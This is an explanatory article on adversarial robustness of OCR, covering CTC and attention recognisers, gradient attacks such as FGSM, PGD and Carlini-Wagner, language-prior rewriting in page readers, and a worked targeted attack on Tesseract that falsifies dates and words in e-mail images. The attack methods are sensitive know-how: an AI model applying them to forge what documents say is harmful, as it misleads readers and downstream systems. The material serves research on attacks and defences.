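# Adversarial robustness of optical character recognition: words, single characters, attacks and defences

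## How machines read text and what an adversarial example is

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts images of text into strings that a computer can store, search and edit. The images may be scanned pages, handwriting, or photographs of street signs and licence plates. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces the field back to the optophone of 1914, which turned printed patterns into tones for a listener, and to Tauschek's template-matching machine of 1929. Databases, translation software and AI agents now use OCR output, so recognition errors pass into those systems.

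An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong output. In OCR, a model called a recogniser turns an image of text into a string. A person still reads the original text in the altered image, but the recogniser outputs something else. How an attacker finds such an alteration depends on how the recogniser produces its string.

### From page to string

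*Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) describes the steps in Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR system. Page layout analysis finds the regions that contain text, and the software cuts each region into images of single lines. Normalisation then scales each line image to match the recogniser's training images. In Tesseract 4, the scaled height is 36 pixels, according to *A Free Lunch?* (Kiessling, 2026). The recogniser converts each line image into a series of probabilities over characters, decoding picks one string from those probabilities, and the system joins the strings from all the lines. For photographs, a text detection model usually replaces layout analysis and outlines each word or line.

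An attacker who changes pixels on the page must account for all of these steps, because rescaling alone alters the pixel values that reach the recogniser.

### Kinds of recogniser

Character-wise processing means cutting a word image into single-character images, processing each one separately and joining the results. Older systems, including GOCR and the legacy version of Tesseract, read text this way. They measure features of each character image that engineers chose by hand (lines, closed loops, intersections) and pass them to a simple classifier. The results depend heavily on where the cuts fall, because no classifier can repair a cut through the middle of an "m".

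Another early design treats each English word as its own class, which avoids cutting the word into characters. Such a classifier has about 90,000 possible outputs and cannot produce a name or price missing from its list. Shi, Bai and Yao (2015), in *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network for Image-based Sequence Recognition*, objected that this design needs a very large model and is hard to extend to Chinese, where the basic combinations can number more than a million.

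CRNN, short for convolutional recurrent neural network, is a word-level recogniser, meaning that it takes an image of a whole word or line and outputs the characters as one sequence. It scales the image to a height of 32 pixels, and its convolutional layers turn the image into a row of feature columns, each describing a narrow vertical slice. Recurrent layers pass information along the row in both directions, so the prediction for one slice can depend on the slices around it. The network outputs a probability distribution over the alphabet for each column.

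The training data pair each image with a string but do not mark which columns belong to which character. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a training loss that handles this by summing over all ways of aligning columns with characters. OCR adopted it from speech recognition, according to *Scene Text Detection and Recognition* (2018). CTC adds one symbol to the alphabet, the blank token, which means "no character here". An alignment assigns one symbol to each column. The decoder turns an alignment into a string by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks.

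Song and Shmatikov give the alignment c, a, a, blank, t, t. Merging repeats leaves c, a, blank, t, and deleting the blank leaves "cat". A double letter survives only if a blank separates the two letters, so l, blank, l gives "ll", but l, l gives "l".

Write $x$ for the image, $t$ for the string, $M$ for the number of columns and $y^i_s$ for the probability of symbol $s$ in column $i$. With $A(t)$ as the set of all alignments that collapse to $t$, the probability of the string is

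$$p(t\mid x)=\sum_{a\in A(t)}\ \prod_{i=1}^{M} y^{i}_{a_i}$$

and the CTC loss is $-\log p(t\mid x)$. Even for "cat" and six columns, $A(t)$ has 84 members. For a whole line it is far too large to list, and a dynamic-programming method, the forward-backward algorithm, computes the sum without listing it.

Greedy decoding, the quickest method, takes the most likely symbol in each column and collapses the result. This can miss the most likely string. Suppose an image has two columns, and in each the blank has a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding picks two blanks, which collapse to an empty string with probability 0.36. Three alignments collapse to "a" (a, a; a, blank; blank, a), and together they have probability 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64. Beam search, which Tesseract uses, avoids many such errors by keeping a fixed number of likely alignments at every column and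 adding up the probabilities of those that lead to the same string.

An attention decoder has no columns to collapse. It writes characters one at a time, and each depends on the image and on what the decoder has already written. *Utilizing Resource-Rich Language Datasets for End-to-End Scene Text Recognition in Resource-Poor Languages* (2021) gives the probability of a string $c_1,\dots,c_T$ as

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_T\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{T}P(c_k\mid c_1,\dots,c_{k-1},x)$$

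In the CTC formula, the symbol chosen in one column does not affect the probabilities in another, so context enters only through the image features. In the attention formula, the probability of each character depends on the characters already written. A decoder that has just written "th" may therefore give "e" a high probability even where the ink is faint, and an early mistake changes the probabilities of all later characters.

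TrOCR, from 2021, builds on the same principle with transformers, networks that relate all parts of their input to one another. It resizes a line image to 384 by 384 pixels, cuts it into 576 patches, encodes them and decodes the text step by step, as *Extending TrOCR for Text Localization-Free OCR of Full-Page Scanned Receipt Images* (2022) explains. The decoder starts out as a pre-trained language model and writes in wordpieces, or fragments of words, so one step can produce several characters. The three versions have 62, 334 and 558 million parameters, according to *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (2023). TrOCR accepts only single cropped lines, so a separate step must find them first.

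Generative page readers, vision-language models that read a whole page and write out its text or markup, drop that requirement. The encoder in *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) divides a page image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches and compresses them into 256 vision tokens, vectors that the language model takes in alongside text. A decoder with 3 billion parameters, about 570 million of them active at any step, then writes the page. When the page had fewer than ten text tokens per vision token, the model decoded with 97% precision; at twenty to one, accuracy fell to about 60%. Its successor, *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2026), reorders the visual information according to content before decoding. It raised the overall score on OmniDocBench v1.5, a test of full-page transcription, from 87.36 to 91.09.

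A page reader's output depends partly on the image and partly on what the model has learned about language. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how much the original DeepSeek-OCR relies on language by scrambling sentences and words so that they no longer made sense. Its performance dropped from about 90% to 20%. The comparison included 13 other models, and the traditional pipeline systems among them were much more robust to the scrambling.

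### What is in use in 2026

The newer designs have not displaced the older ones. Li and colleagues describe modular toolkits, generative page readers, general-purpose vision-language models and commercial services existing side by side, along with hybrids that find the regions of a page and then use a generative model to read each one. Their representative systems include no fixed-dictionary word classifier. They do include Tesseract, but its current recogniser uses CTC and no longer cuts out individual characters.

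New systems still use CTC. PP-OCRv6, which Baidu released in June 2026, trains with an additional character-by-character decoder but then discards it and reads with CTC alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PP-OCRv6* that a 34.5-million-parameter system reaches 83.2% recognition accuracy, ahead of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The benchmark is Baidu's own, so the ranking is weaker evidence for CTC than the fact that a company with access to large models still builds small CTC ones. In work on historical documents, Kiessling finds that compact CTC line recognisers are still the main tool, because generative models are expensive, need large training sets and sometimes write text that is not on the page.

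TrOCR is also still used as a base for new scripts. *Adapting TrOCR for Printed Tigrinya Text Recognition* (2026) adapts it to the Ge'ez script of Ethiopia and Eritrea. For full pages, generative models lead. The top two systems on OmniDocBench v1.6 in October 2026 were TeleOCR (96.91), a hybrid, and OvisOCR2 (96.47), which generates the whole page at once. Attacks on CTC recognisers from 2018 or 2020 concern a design that people still deploy, though with different weights and better training data. They are weak evidence about page readers, whose decoders work differently.

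### Adversarial examples, limits and access

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why tiny changes can have large effects. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, all the shifts move the sum in the same direction. With $n$ pixels and an average weight magnitude of $m$, the sum moves by $\varepsilon m n$, so the total change grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes by only $\varepsilon$. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

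The change an attacker makes is the perturbation $\delta$, and the altered image is $x'=x+\delta$. To keep the text legible, researchers usually limit the size of $\delta$ in one of two ways:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|$$

The L2 norm measures the total change over all pixels, and the L-infinity norm measures the largest change to any single pixel. In a grey-scale word image of 100 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning one white pixel black gives 1 on both measures. Shifting all 3,200 pixels by 8/255, which changes the image only faintly, gives about 0.03 in L-infinity but about 1.77 in L2. Of these two changes, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows only the shift, and an L2 limit of 1 allows only the single black pixel.

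Neither norm measures legibility. Goodfellow and colleagues used an L-infinity limit of 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and noted that people can still read the altered images easily because each pixel is essentially either ink or paper. The same limit would badly distort a colour photograph. Limits from photograph research therefore do not transfer directly to black print on white paper.

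The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the size of the change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box settings by how much the output reveals. Some models return confidence scores, and others only a label from a known list. A deployed page reader typically returns only a string of any length. An attacker without the weights can also compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real one.

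An untargeted attack succeeds if the system outputs any wrong string, while a targeted attack must make it output a string chosen in advance, such as a different amount on an invoice. Targeted attacks are harder because the output must match the chosen string in length and in every character.

### Three ways to compute a perturbation

Let $L(x,y)$ be the model's loss for image $x$ and correct output $y$. For a recogniser this can be the CTC loss or the negative logarithm of the attention decoder's probability. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by the full permitted amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

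$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient computation. On MNIST in 2014, with $\varepsilon=0.25$, it raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired output and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that output.

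Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$. After each one the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings any pixel that has strayed too far back within $\varepsilon$ of its original value:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{k},y)\big)\Big)$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD on image classifiers from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Isolated, stronger perturbations could still exist, so withstanding PGD is good evidence of robustness but not proof. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes that PGD has since become the standard attack for testing defences.

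FGSM and PGD fix the size of the perturbation and look for the most damage. The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks instead for the smallest perturbation that works:

$$\min_{\delta}\ D(x,x+\delta)+c\cdot g(x+\delta)$$

Here $D$ is a distance such as the L2 norm, and $g$ is a function that is low when the attack reaches its goal. A larger constant $c$ gives more weight to the attack's success and less to keeping the image inconspicuous.

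### Measuring the damage

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the true text gives the character error rate, the usual measure in recognition research, as in *Impact of Ground Truth Quality on Handwriting Recognition* (2023). Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker reaches the goal, and the figure means little until one knows the goal. Suppose someone attacks four images of the word "cat" and wants the output "car":

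| Output | Edits needed to correct it | Character error rate | Wrong string? | Target reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| at | 1 | 0.33 | yes | no |
| car | 1 | 0.33 | yes | yes |
| concatenate | 8 | 2.67 | yes | no |

For the same four outputs, the untargeted success rate is 75% and the targeted rate is 25%. The average character error rate is 0.83, and most of that comes from one overlong output, since the rate can exceed 1. Without an attack, the best model in Kiessling's test on historical lines in 33 languages had a rate of 0.07.

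Whole pages need a stricter rule, since a single wrong comma on a page of 3,000 characters would make the whole string count as wrong. Sun and colleagues therefore count an untargeted attack as successful only if the similarity between the outputs before and after it falls to 0.05 or less, where 1 means identical. For a targeted attack, the character error rate can understate success. Changing one digit of a bank account number barely changes the rate, but may be all the attacker wants.

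## What changes when the output is a word instead of one character

Researchers sometimes test OCR attacks and defences on single characters instead of words, usually with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, or EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters. Every image has the same size and shows one character, which a classifier must label as one of ten digits or 26 letters. In *TopoReformer*, Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025) tested purification (passing an image through a model meant to remove perturbations) on both datasets, which they chose because the characters closely resemble the usual input of OCR systems.

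Recognising a word is a different task from recognising a single digit, even though the images may be similar. An attack's success rate on digits is a poor guide to its success rate on words, because most of the differences between the two tasks favour either the attacker or the defender.

### Many wrong strings, one target

A digit classifier can give nine wrong answers. The version of Tesseract that Song and Shmatikov attacked in 2018 has an alphabet of 110 characters, including capitals, digits and symbols, so a seven-letter word has about 1,640 neighbours that are one edit away: 763 substitutions, 873 insertions and up to seven deletions. This helps the attacker, because an untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any of these neighbours or any string further off.

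Targeted attacks are harder on words than on single characters because the output must match the whole target string. If an attack succeeds on 90% of single characters, and a word needs three independent changes, all three succeed in about 73% of cases (0.9³). The success rate is lower still if the attack accidentally alters other letters. CTC makes the attack slightly easier, because any alignment that collapses to the target string counts as a success.

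Song and Shmatikov argue that a larger alphabet also makes targeted attacks harder, contrasting Tesseract's 110 characters with the 26 letters of speech recognisers, but they did not test the effect of alphabet size separately. Kumar and colleagues' results on undefended classifiers suggest that the number of labels alone is a poor guide to robustness. After PGD with a limit of 0.01, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.6% on MNIST and 72.7% on EMNIST. Under the stronger of their two Carlini-Wagner settings, the score was lower on MNIST, at 4.3%, than on EMNIST, at 33.9%.

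A generative page reader chooses from a far larger set. DeepSeek-OCR, for example, has a vocabulary of 128,827 tokens (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026). A generative reader can also keep writing until it reaches its token limit, whereas a CTC recogniser cannot write more characters than the image has columns. *Reading or Guessing?*, the paper that reports the vocabulary figure, compared five vision-language models with two traditional recognisers on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic. Without any attack, the vision-language models fell into loops of repeated text in up to 1.5% of outputs, while Tesseract and the historical-print recogniser Kraken never did. An attacker who only wants to ruin a page's transcription can try to trigger such a loop.

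### A letter depends on its neighbours

An MNIST classifier takes a single digit as input. In a word-level recogniser, the features of each letter also depend on the letters around it. In Song and Shmatikov's example, even if a perturbation on the first two letters of "include" makes Tesseract output "exclude", the same perturbation on the first two letters of "internally" need not produce "externally", because the following letters change the features the network computes for "in".

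Likewise, an adversarial image of a word that works in one document may fail in another, so the attacker has to compute it again for each new line. This helps the defender, because attackers can't build up a stock of adversarial letters and paste them wherever they are useful. Character-wise processing removes that protection because it classifies each letter separately. A perturbed "a" that works once should then work in any word, provided the segmentation cuts fall in the same places.

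Context also gives the attacker more pixels to use. In *FAWA*, Chen, Sun and Xu (2020) attacked Calamari, an open-source CTC recogniser, and found that their attack altered the neighbouring letters as well as the target letter. They consider this a drawback because it increases the total perturbation. It also means that an attacker can sometimes change how a letter is read without altering its pixels, though a perturbation placed entirely to one side of the letter works much less reliably.

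### White paper and noisy images

Most text appears on a white background, where faint noise is easier to see than in a photograph. This is a difference between text and photographs more than between words and characters, since MNIST digits also have a plain background. But a page has far more empty space where noise would be visible than an image of a single digit does.

Attacks on white paper also need larger perturbations. To turn "parts" into "ports", Chen and colleagues needed a mean squared pixel change of 55.8 on white and 15.5 on grey, a difference they attributed to the lower contrast on grey. A white pixel is also already at its maximum value, so the attacker can only darken it. These limits help the defender if a person looks at the image, but visible noise doesn't hinder the attacker if software processes an invoice that nobody opens.

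A digit classifier always outputs a digit, however bad the image, whereas Tesseract can reject an image and return nothing. Song and Shmatikov show a perturbed image of "implicitly" that Tesseract rejected at an L2 distance of 2.34, which is below the average distances of their attacks in 16 fonts (2.73 to 3.36). Rejection makes targeted attacks harder, but it does not stop an attacker for whom a missing word is enough.

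Newer OCR models seem less likely to return empty output. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) tested recent models on a wide range of scripts, many of them unfamiliar to the models. On average, 68.4% of outputs were in the wrong script, 13.1% were junk such as strings of repeated digits, and only 6.0% were empty. This evidence is indirect, because an unfamiliar script differs from a noisy image, but it gives little reason to expect a generative model to reject a perturbed page as Tesseract does.

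### Similar words with opposite meanings

Text violates an assumption behind many defences for image classifiers, which is that two nearly identical images should have the same label. A slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but changing a few strokes turns "hire" into "fire". Song and Shmatikov built their attack on Tesseract from such pairs of lookalike antonyms.

Suppose six black pixels are enough to close the gap in a "c" and make it an "e". With pixel values from 0 to 1, the two images are $\sqrt{6}\approx 2.45$ apart in the L2 norm. The faint grey shift described earlier, which leaves every letter of a word legible, already has an L2 norm of 1.77. A defender who trains a recogniser to give the same output everywhere within a distance of 2.5 therefore trains it to confuse "c" with "e".

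Single characters can also be mistaken for each other, since a 1 can look like a 7. The consequences are greater in running text, because changing one letter can reverse the meaning of a sentence and still leave good English. An attacker therefore needs to change the image only slightly, and the error is hard to spot in the output.

### A toy example: deleting a letter under CTC

A single-letter classifier can only mistake one letter for another. A word recogniser that uses CTC can also output a blank token, which makes it easy for an attack to delete a letter.

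Take an image of "cat" in which the "a" occupies one column. In that column the recogniser gives "a" a probability of 0.60, the blank 0.30 and "o" 0.02, with the rest spread over other symbols. Greedy decoding reads "a". The attacker can make the blank win, which gives "ct", or make "o" win, which gives "cot". The network turns a score for each symbol into a probability, and the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two scores. The gaps the attacker has to close are

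$$\log\frac{0.60}{0.30}=0.69\qquad\text{and}\qquad\log\frac{0.60}{0.02}=3.40$$

By this measure, replacing the letter is almost five times as hard as deleting it. Deletion is easier because a recogniser trained with CTC outputs blanks between letters and wherever it finds nothing clear to read, so the blank is often the second most likely output. Blurring the "a" may be enough to delete it, whereas replacing it with an "o" requires adding evidence of an "o" to the image. Chen and colleagues give the same explanation for their measurements on Calamari, where deletions needed the smallest perturbations.

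The toy example leaves out several things, including that a letter usually covers more than one column. If the "a" covers three identical columns, a deletion has to turn all of them into blanks, which takes a total change of 3 × 0.69 = 2.08. A replacement needs an "o" in only one column and blanks in the other two, which takes 3.40 + 2 × 0.69 = 4.79. Deletion still takes a smaller change, but the ratio of replacement to deletion falls from 4.9 to 2.3.

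The gap between two scores does not measure how much the pixels must change. Changing one pixel affects the scores of several symbols in several columns, and an "a" that already looks like an "o" may need very little ink to be read as one. Beam search adds up the probabilities of many alignments, so the attacker does not need to give the target symbol the highest score in every column, and doing so does not always produce the target word. The attacker must also keep the "c" and the "t" in the output.

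An attacker can also delete one letter from a pair such as "ll" by turning the blank between them into a third "l", so that decoding merges them all into one. An attention decoder has no blank token, so none of these sums apply to it. To delete a letter there, the attacker has to make the decoder skip ahead or stop early.

### From character accuracy to word accuracy

Let $p$ be the share of characters that a recogniser reads correctly and $n$ the length of a word. If errors are independent of one another,

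$$P(\text{whole word correct})=p^n$$

An attack that modestly reduces accuracy on single characters can seriously reduce accuracy on words. If a recogniser reads each character correctly with probability $p=0.98$, and errors are independent, it reads an eight-letter word correctly with probability 0.98⁸ = 0.85. If an untargeted attack lowers $p$ to 0.90, word accuracy falls to 0.43.

The formula is only a rough guide, because errors are not independent. If no word ever contains more than one error, word accuracy is $1-n(1-p)$, or 0.84 in the example. If all the errors fall in the same few words, it is $p$ itself, or 0.98. The formula's result is close to the worst case. Under a strong attack, the formula is even less informative. At $p=0.80$ it gives 0.17, but the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.80.

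Karamolegkou and colleagues report that Kraken and LightOnOCR, a vision-language model, both had a median character error rate of 4.1% on the Ancient Greek pages, but Kraken got 11.7% of words wrong and LightOnOCR 17.8%. With $p=0.959$, the formula gives these word error rates only if the average word length is 3.0 for Kraken and 4.7 for LightOnOCR, but both read the same pages. It is more likely that Kraken's errors cluster in fewer words.

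The formula also treats all strings of the same length alike, but recognisers read familiar words better. In *On Vocabulary Reliance in Scene Text Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained four designs on the same synthetic images and tested them on photographs of words. One of them, CRNN, read 91.1% of the words that occurred in its training data and 68.7% of those that did not. To match these results for six-letter words, the formula would need $p=0.985$ for the familiar words and $p=0.939$ for the unfamiliar ones.

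Some of that gap could come from harder images. Models trained on random strings, which teach no vocabulary, still did about 10 points worse on the unseen words. When the training data contained only a small vocabulary, the gap grew to 33 points for an attention decoder and 18 for a CTC decoder, both without extra layers for context. These models date from 2020 or earlier, but the results show that even a CTC recogniser learns which strings are likely.

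### How far recent readers rely on language

Such expectations, called language priors, are much stronger in readers that use a language model as their decoder. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) describes multimodal models that misread meaningless text in photographs as plausible words. In 2026 several groups measured this effect using text that is perfectly legible but makes no sense.

Models differ widely in the size of the fall that Liang and colleagues measured for DeepSeek-OCR. Their hardest test used pages of random "words" of two to ten letters in mixed case. The table gives the precision of some models on this test, in per cent.

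| Model | Natural text | Random letters | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-v5 (separate detection and recognition) | 94.4 | 89.5 | 4.9 |
| MonkeyOCR 3B | 97.4 | 80.0 | 17.4 |
| GOT-OCR | 98.0 | 57.7 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 98.7 | 56.8 | 41.9 |
| HunyuanOCR | 97.8 | 38.0 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, fewest vision tokens | 88.0 | 19.8 | 68.2 |

DeepSeek-OCR reached 61.7% on the random letters when it used more vision tokens per page, so part of the problem is how little of the image reaches the decoder. The fall may also be partly because random mixed-case strings are unlike anything in the training data.

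Milder changes give a better idea of ordinary use. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 English, Chinese and Korean documents and printed the result clearly, so that the altered text was the correct answer. They classified the mistakes that 15 systems made on scrambled English words. olmOCR-2 had restored the original spelling in 58.6% of the words it got wrong, compared with 27.4% for Qwen3.5-4B and none for the traditional systems Tesseract and docTR. Gemini-3-Flash also restored none, so a general vision-language model does not necessarily rewrite what it reads.

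In the scrambled documents, error rates also rose on the words that had not been altered, from 0.40% to 2.93% for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 0.40% to 0.57% for Tesseract. Errors in different words are therefore correlated, which is another reason to distrust calculations that assume independence. Word length also had the opposite of its effect in the formula. When Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-4B read one highlighted word at a time, it restored 8 to 10% of scrambled words of four to six letters and none of eight or more.

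*HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) introduced a harder test, CHAOS-Bench, which changes one letter in two or three words on a page of an academic paper and measures how many of the altered words appear in the output as printed. In *MonkeyOCRv2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) list scores from 3.0% for dots.ocr to 17.9% for their own model.

These results are hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' test, in which DeepSeek-OCR 2 misread only 6% of the scrambled English words. On CHAOS-Bench, it kept only 6% of the altered words. Changing a single letter leaves a word closer to a real one than scrambling does, and Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B rewrote words mostly when its internal representation of the altered word stayed near that of the original. The two tests also used different pages and scoring. I would not treat either figure as a general rate of rewriting.

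Karamolegkou and colleagues found the same contrast in older scripts. When they garbled letters in Ancient Greek text, the character error rate rose by 13 to 42 points for the vision-language models and by 3 to 6 points for Tesseract and Kraken. Reordering whole words changed the rate by only 0.6 points at most in Greek and 1.7 in Arabic. Familiar spelling therefore seems to matter more than familiar word order. Karamolegkou and colleagues add that the models may be handling unfamiliar letter sequences poorly rather than correcting them.

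OCR models rely more on language as the image gets worse. Liu and colleagues compared coherent and scrambled text at falling resolutions. For PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, the accuracy gap between the two grew from 3.6 points at full resolution to 31.0 points at the lowest.

None of these experiments used adversarial perturbations, but a perturbation also weakens the visual evidence, so the decoder's bias toward likely text should affect the output more under attack. That would help the defender when the original word is much more likely than the attacker's target, but help the attacker when the target fits the sentence just as well. Account numbers and serial codes would get little protection, because one digit is about as likely as another.

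Training can reduce the reliance. In *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, for copying altered words exactly, with guidance from a second model that had the correct text. The guidance weakened as the small model improved. The share of altered words it kept on CHAOS-Bench rose from 4.0% to 59.9%, and its score for ordinary pages on OmniDocBench v1.6 rose from 80.1 to 91.2.

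## Computing a targeted attack on a CTC recogniser

Song and Shmatikov published the first targeted attack on a word-level recogniser in 2018. They attacked Tesseract 4.00 alpha, a test release of the version that introduced Tesseract's neural recogniser. Their success rates are now out of date, but later white-box attacks on CTC recognisers use the same loss and differ mainly in how they keep the perturbation small or inconspicuous.

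The attacker in this study knows the preprocessing, the recogniser's weights, the decoding method and any software that processes the text afterwards. This is realistic for Tesseract, because its code and trained weights are public. Song and Shmatikov loaded the weights into their own copy of the network, used it to compute the adversarial images, and then ran Tesseract itself on those images. The network has one convolutional layer, a pooling layer that cuts the width to a third, four recurrent layers and an output of 111 probabilities per column. A line image 300 pixels wide therefore gives 100 columns.

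### The objective

With $t'$ for the string that the attacker wants, the attack solves

$$\min_{x'}\; c\cdot L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x',t')+\|x'-x\|_2^2\qquad\text{with every pixel between } x_{\min}\text{ and }x_{\max}$$

This has the form of the Carlini-Wagner attack, with the CTC loss measuring success. Because that loss sums over all alignments, the attacker can leave gradient descent to determine which columns should hold which letters of the new word.

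For single words, Song and Shmatikov set the constant $c$ to 20. Raising the target's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the CTC loss by 0.59 and the first term by 11.8, so it reduces the overall objective as long as the squared distance increases by less than 11.8. For comparison, the average distance for words in Arial was 3.1, or 9.6 when squared.

If $c$ is too small, gradient descent can settle on an image that the recogniser still reads correctly. If $c$ is too large, the attack adds perturbation to raise the target's probability when it is already high enough. Carlini and Wagner's loss for classifiers stops falling once the target class leads by a chosen margin. The CTC loss keeps falling until the target's probability reaches 1, so the choice of $c$ matters more.

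An ordinary gradient step could also push a pixel outside its valid range. PGD corrects this after each step, whereas Song and Shmatikov avoid it with a change of variable, also taken from Carlini and Wagner. They optimise a new variable $\omega_j$ for each pixel $j$, which can take any value, and compute the pixel from it:

$$x'_j=\frac{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}{2}\,\tanh(\omega_j)+\frac{x_{\max}+x_{\min}}{2}$$

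The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always stays within its limits. Tesseract's limits are −1 and 1, which reduces the formula to $x'_j=\tanh(\omega_j)$. (The version printed in the 2018 paper has an extra factor of one half and would reach only from −0.5 to 0.5, presumably a slip.)

White paper is awkward for this method because a pixel at the limit would need an infinite $\omega_j$. The attacker has to start slightly inside the limit, where pixels change slowly. At a value of 0.99, a step of 0.01 in $\omega_j$ moves the pixel by only 0.0002. Song and Shmatikov ran 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.01, using Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step for each variable.

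### Choosing a target that looks similar

The formula accepts any target string, but some targets need more perturbation than others. In 2020, Chen and colleagues measured the difference by running the same objective on Calamari. They sorted replacement letters into easy and hard according to how similar they were to the original letter, based on the recogniser's own scores. In Arial, the mean squared pixel change was 56.3 for the easy replacements and 73.8 for the hard ones.

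Song and Shmatikov found their lookalike antonyms by searching WordNet, a lexical database of English, for pairs with a small edit distance. The limit was two edits for words of up to five letters, three for words of six to nine, and four for longer ones. Both words had to be the same part of speech so that the altered sentence would still be grammatical. This gave 120 pairs, including presence/absence, ascend/descend and superiority/inferiority. Edit distance is a rough measure of visual similarity, since replacing "c" with "e" counts the same as replacing "i" with "m".

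An altered sentence can be grammatical but make no sense. For example, changing "fired" to "hired" in a sentence about someone who carelessly fired a barn makes it say that the person carelessly hired the barn. Song and Shmatikov suggest scoring each altered sentence with a language model and dropping the unlikely ones. This would not catch every problem, because a sentence may be plausible with either "glad" or "sad" even when only one fits the rest of the letter.

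### Results on single words

They rendered the words in 16 fonts (four typefaces in four styles each). The table gives the percentage of words for which Tesseract output exactly the chosen antonym.

| Typeface | Regular | Bold | Italic | Bold italic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arial | 94.2 | 96.7 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Courier | 79.2 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Georgia | 91.7 | 94.2 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| Times New Roman | 88.3 | 91.7 | 90.0 | 96.7 |

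The average is about 93%. Tesseract read between 96.7% and 100% of the words correctly on the clean images. It rejected at most one adversarial image per font, so in nearly all the failed attacks it returned a string other than the target.

The changes were small. When pixel values run from −1 to 1, turning one white pixel black adds 4 to the squared distance. If the reported distances use that scale, the average change for Arial is equivalent to turning two or three white pixels black, but it is spread thinly over the word.

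The low figure for regular Courier may be due more to the attack settings than to the font. Song and Shmatikov used the same $c$ for every word and stopped after 1,000 steps. With the same objective on Calamari, Chen and colleagues reached the target on every word image in five fonts, and Courier needed the smallest perturbations. Replacing a letter took 266 to 345 steps on average, depending on the font and the letter, and deleting one took 43 to 178. But Chen and colleagues' targets were only one edit away from the original word, which makes them easier than many of Song and Shmatikov's antonyms.

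### Altering a document

To attack a page, Song and Shmatikov find the line that contains the chosen word and compute an adversarial image of that whole line. The target string is the full line with the one word changed, so the attack also has to preserve the other words. They then put the new line image back in the page, leaving all other lines unchanged.

They demonstrated this on e-mails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, which they rendered as clean images. In one, the sender invites her to a dinner on Tuesday, May 19. In Tesseract's output, the dinner was on Thursday, May 21, a request for 5 minutes of her time became a request for 50, and the sender's name changed from Terry to Jerry. The attacker had to make the new weekday and date match, because a mismatch such as Thursday, May 18 would have revealed the change.

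Another message welcomes President Obama's decision to increase US forces in Afghanistan. The attack changed "increase" to "decrease" and "increases" to "decreases", so the output described a US withdrawal. It left unchanged a later statement that the allies would "also" make a substantial increase. A careful reader might notice that "also" no longer fits, but nothing else in the text looks wrong.

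Opportunities for such changes are common. Words from the antonym list occurred in 2,207 of the 7,945 e-mails, about three times in each of those. However, the two e-mails are demonstrations and do not give a success rate for whole documents.

### Fooling a classifier that reads the output

Recognised text often goes straight into another program without anyone reading it. The attacker then needs a string that misleads that program, which need not be good English. Song and Shmatikov choose the string with a greedy procedure, which they first tested on classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative.

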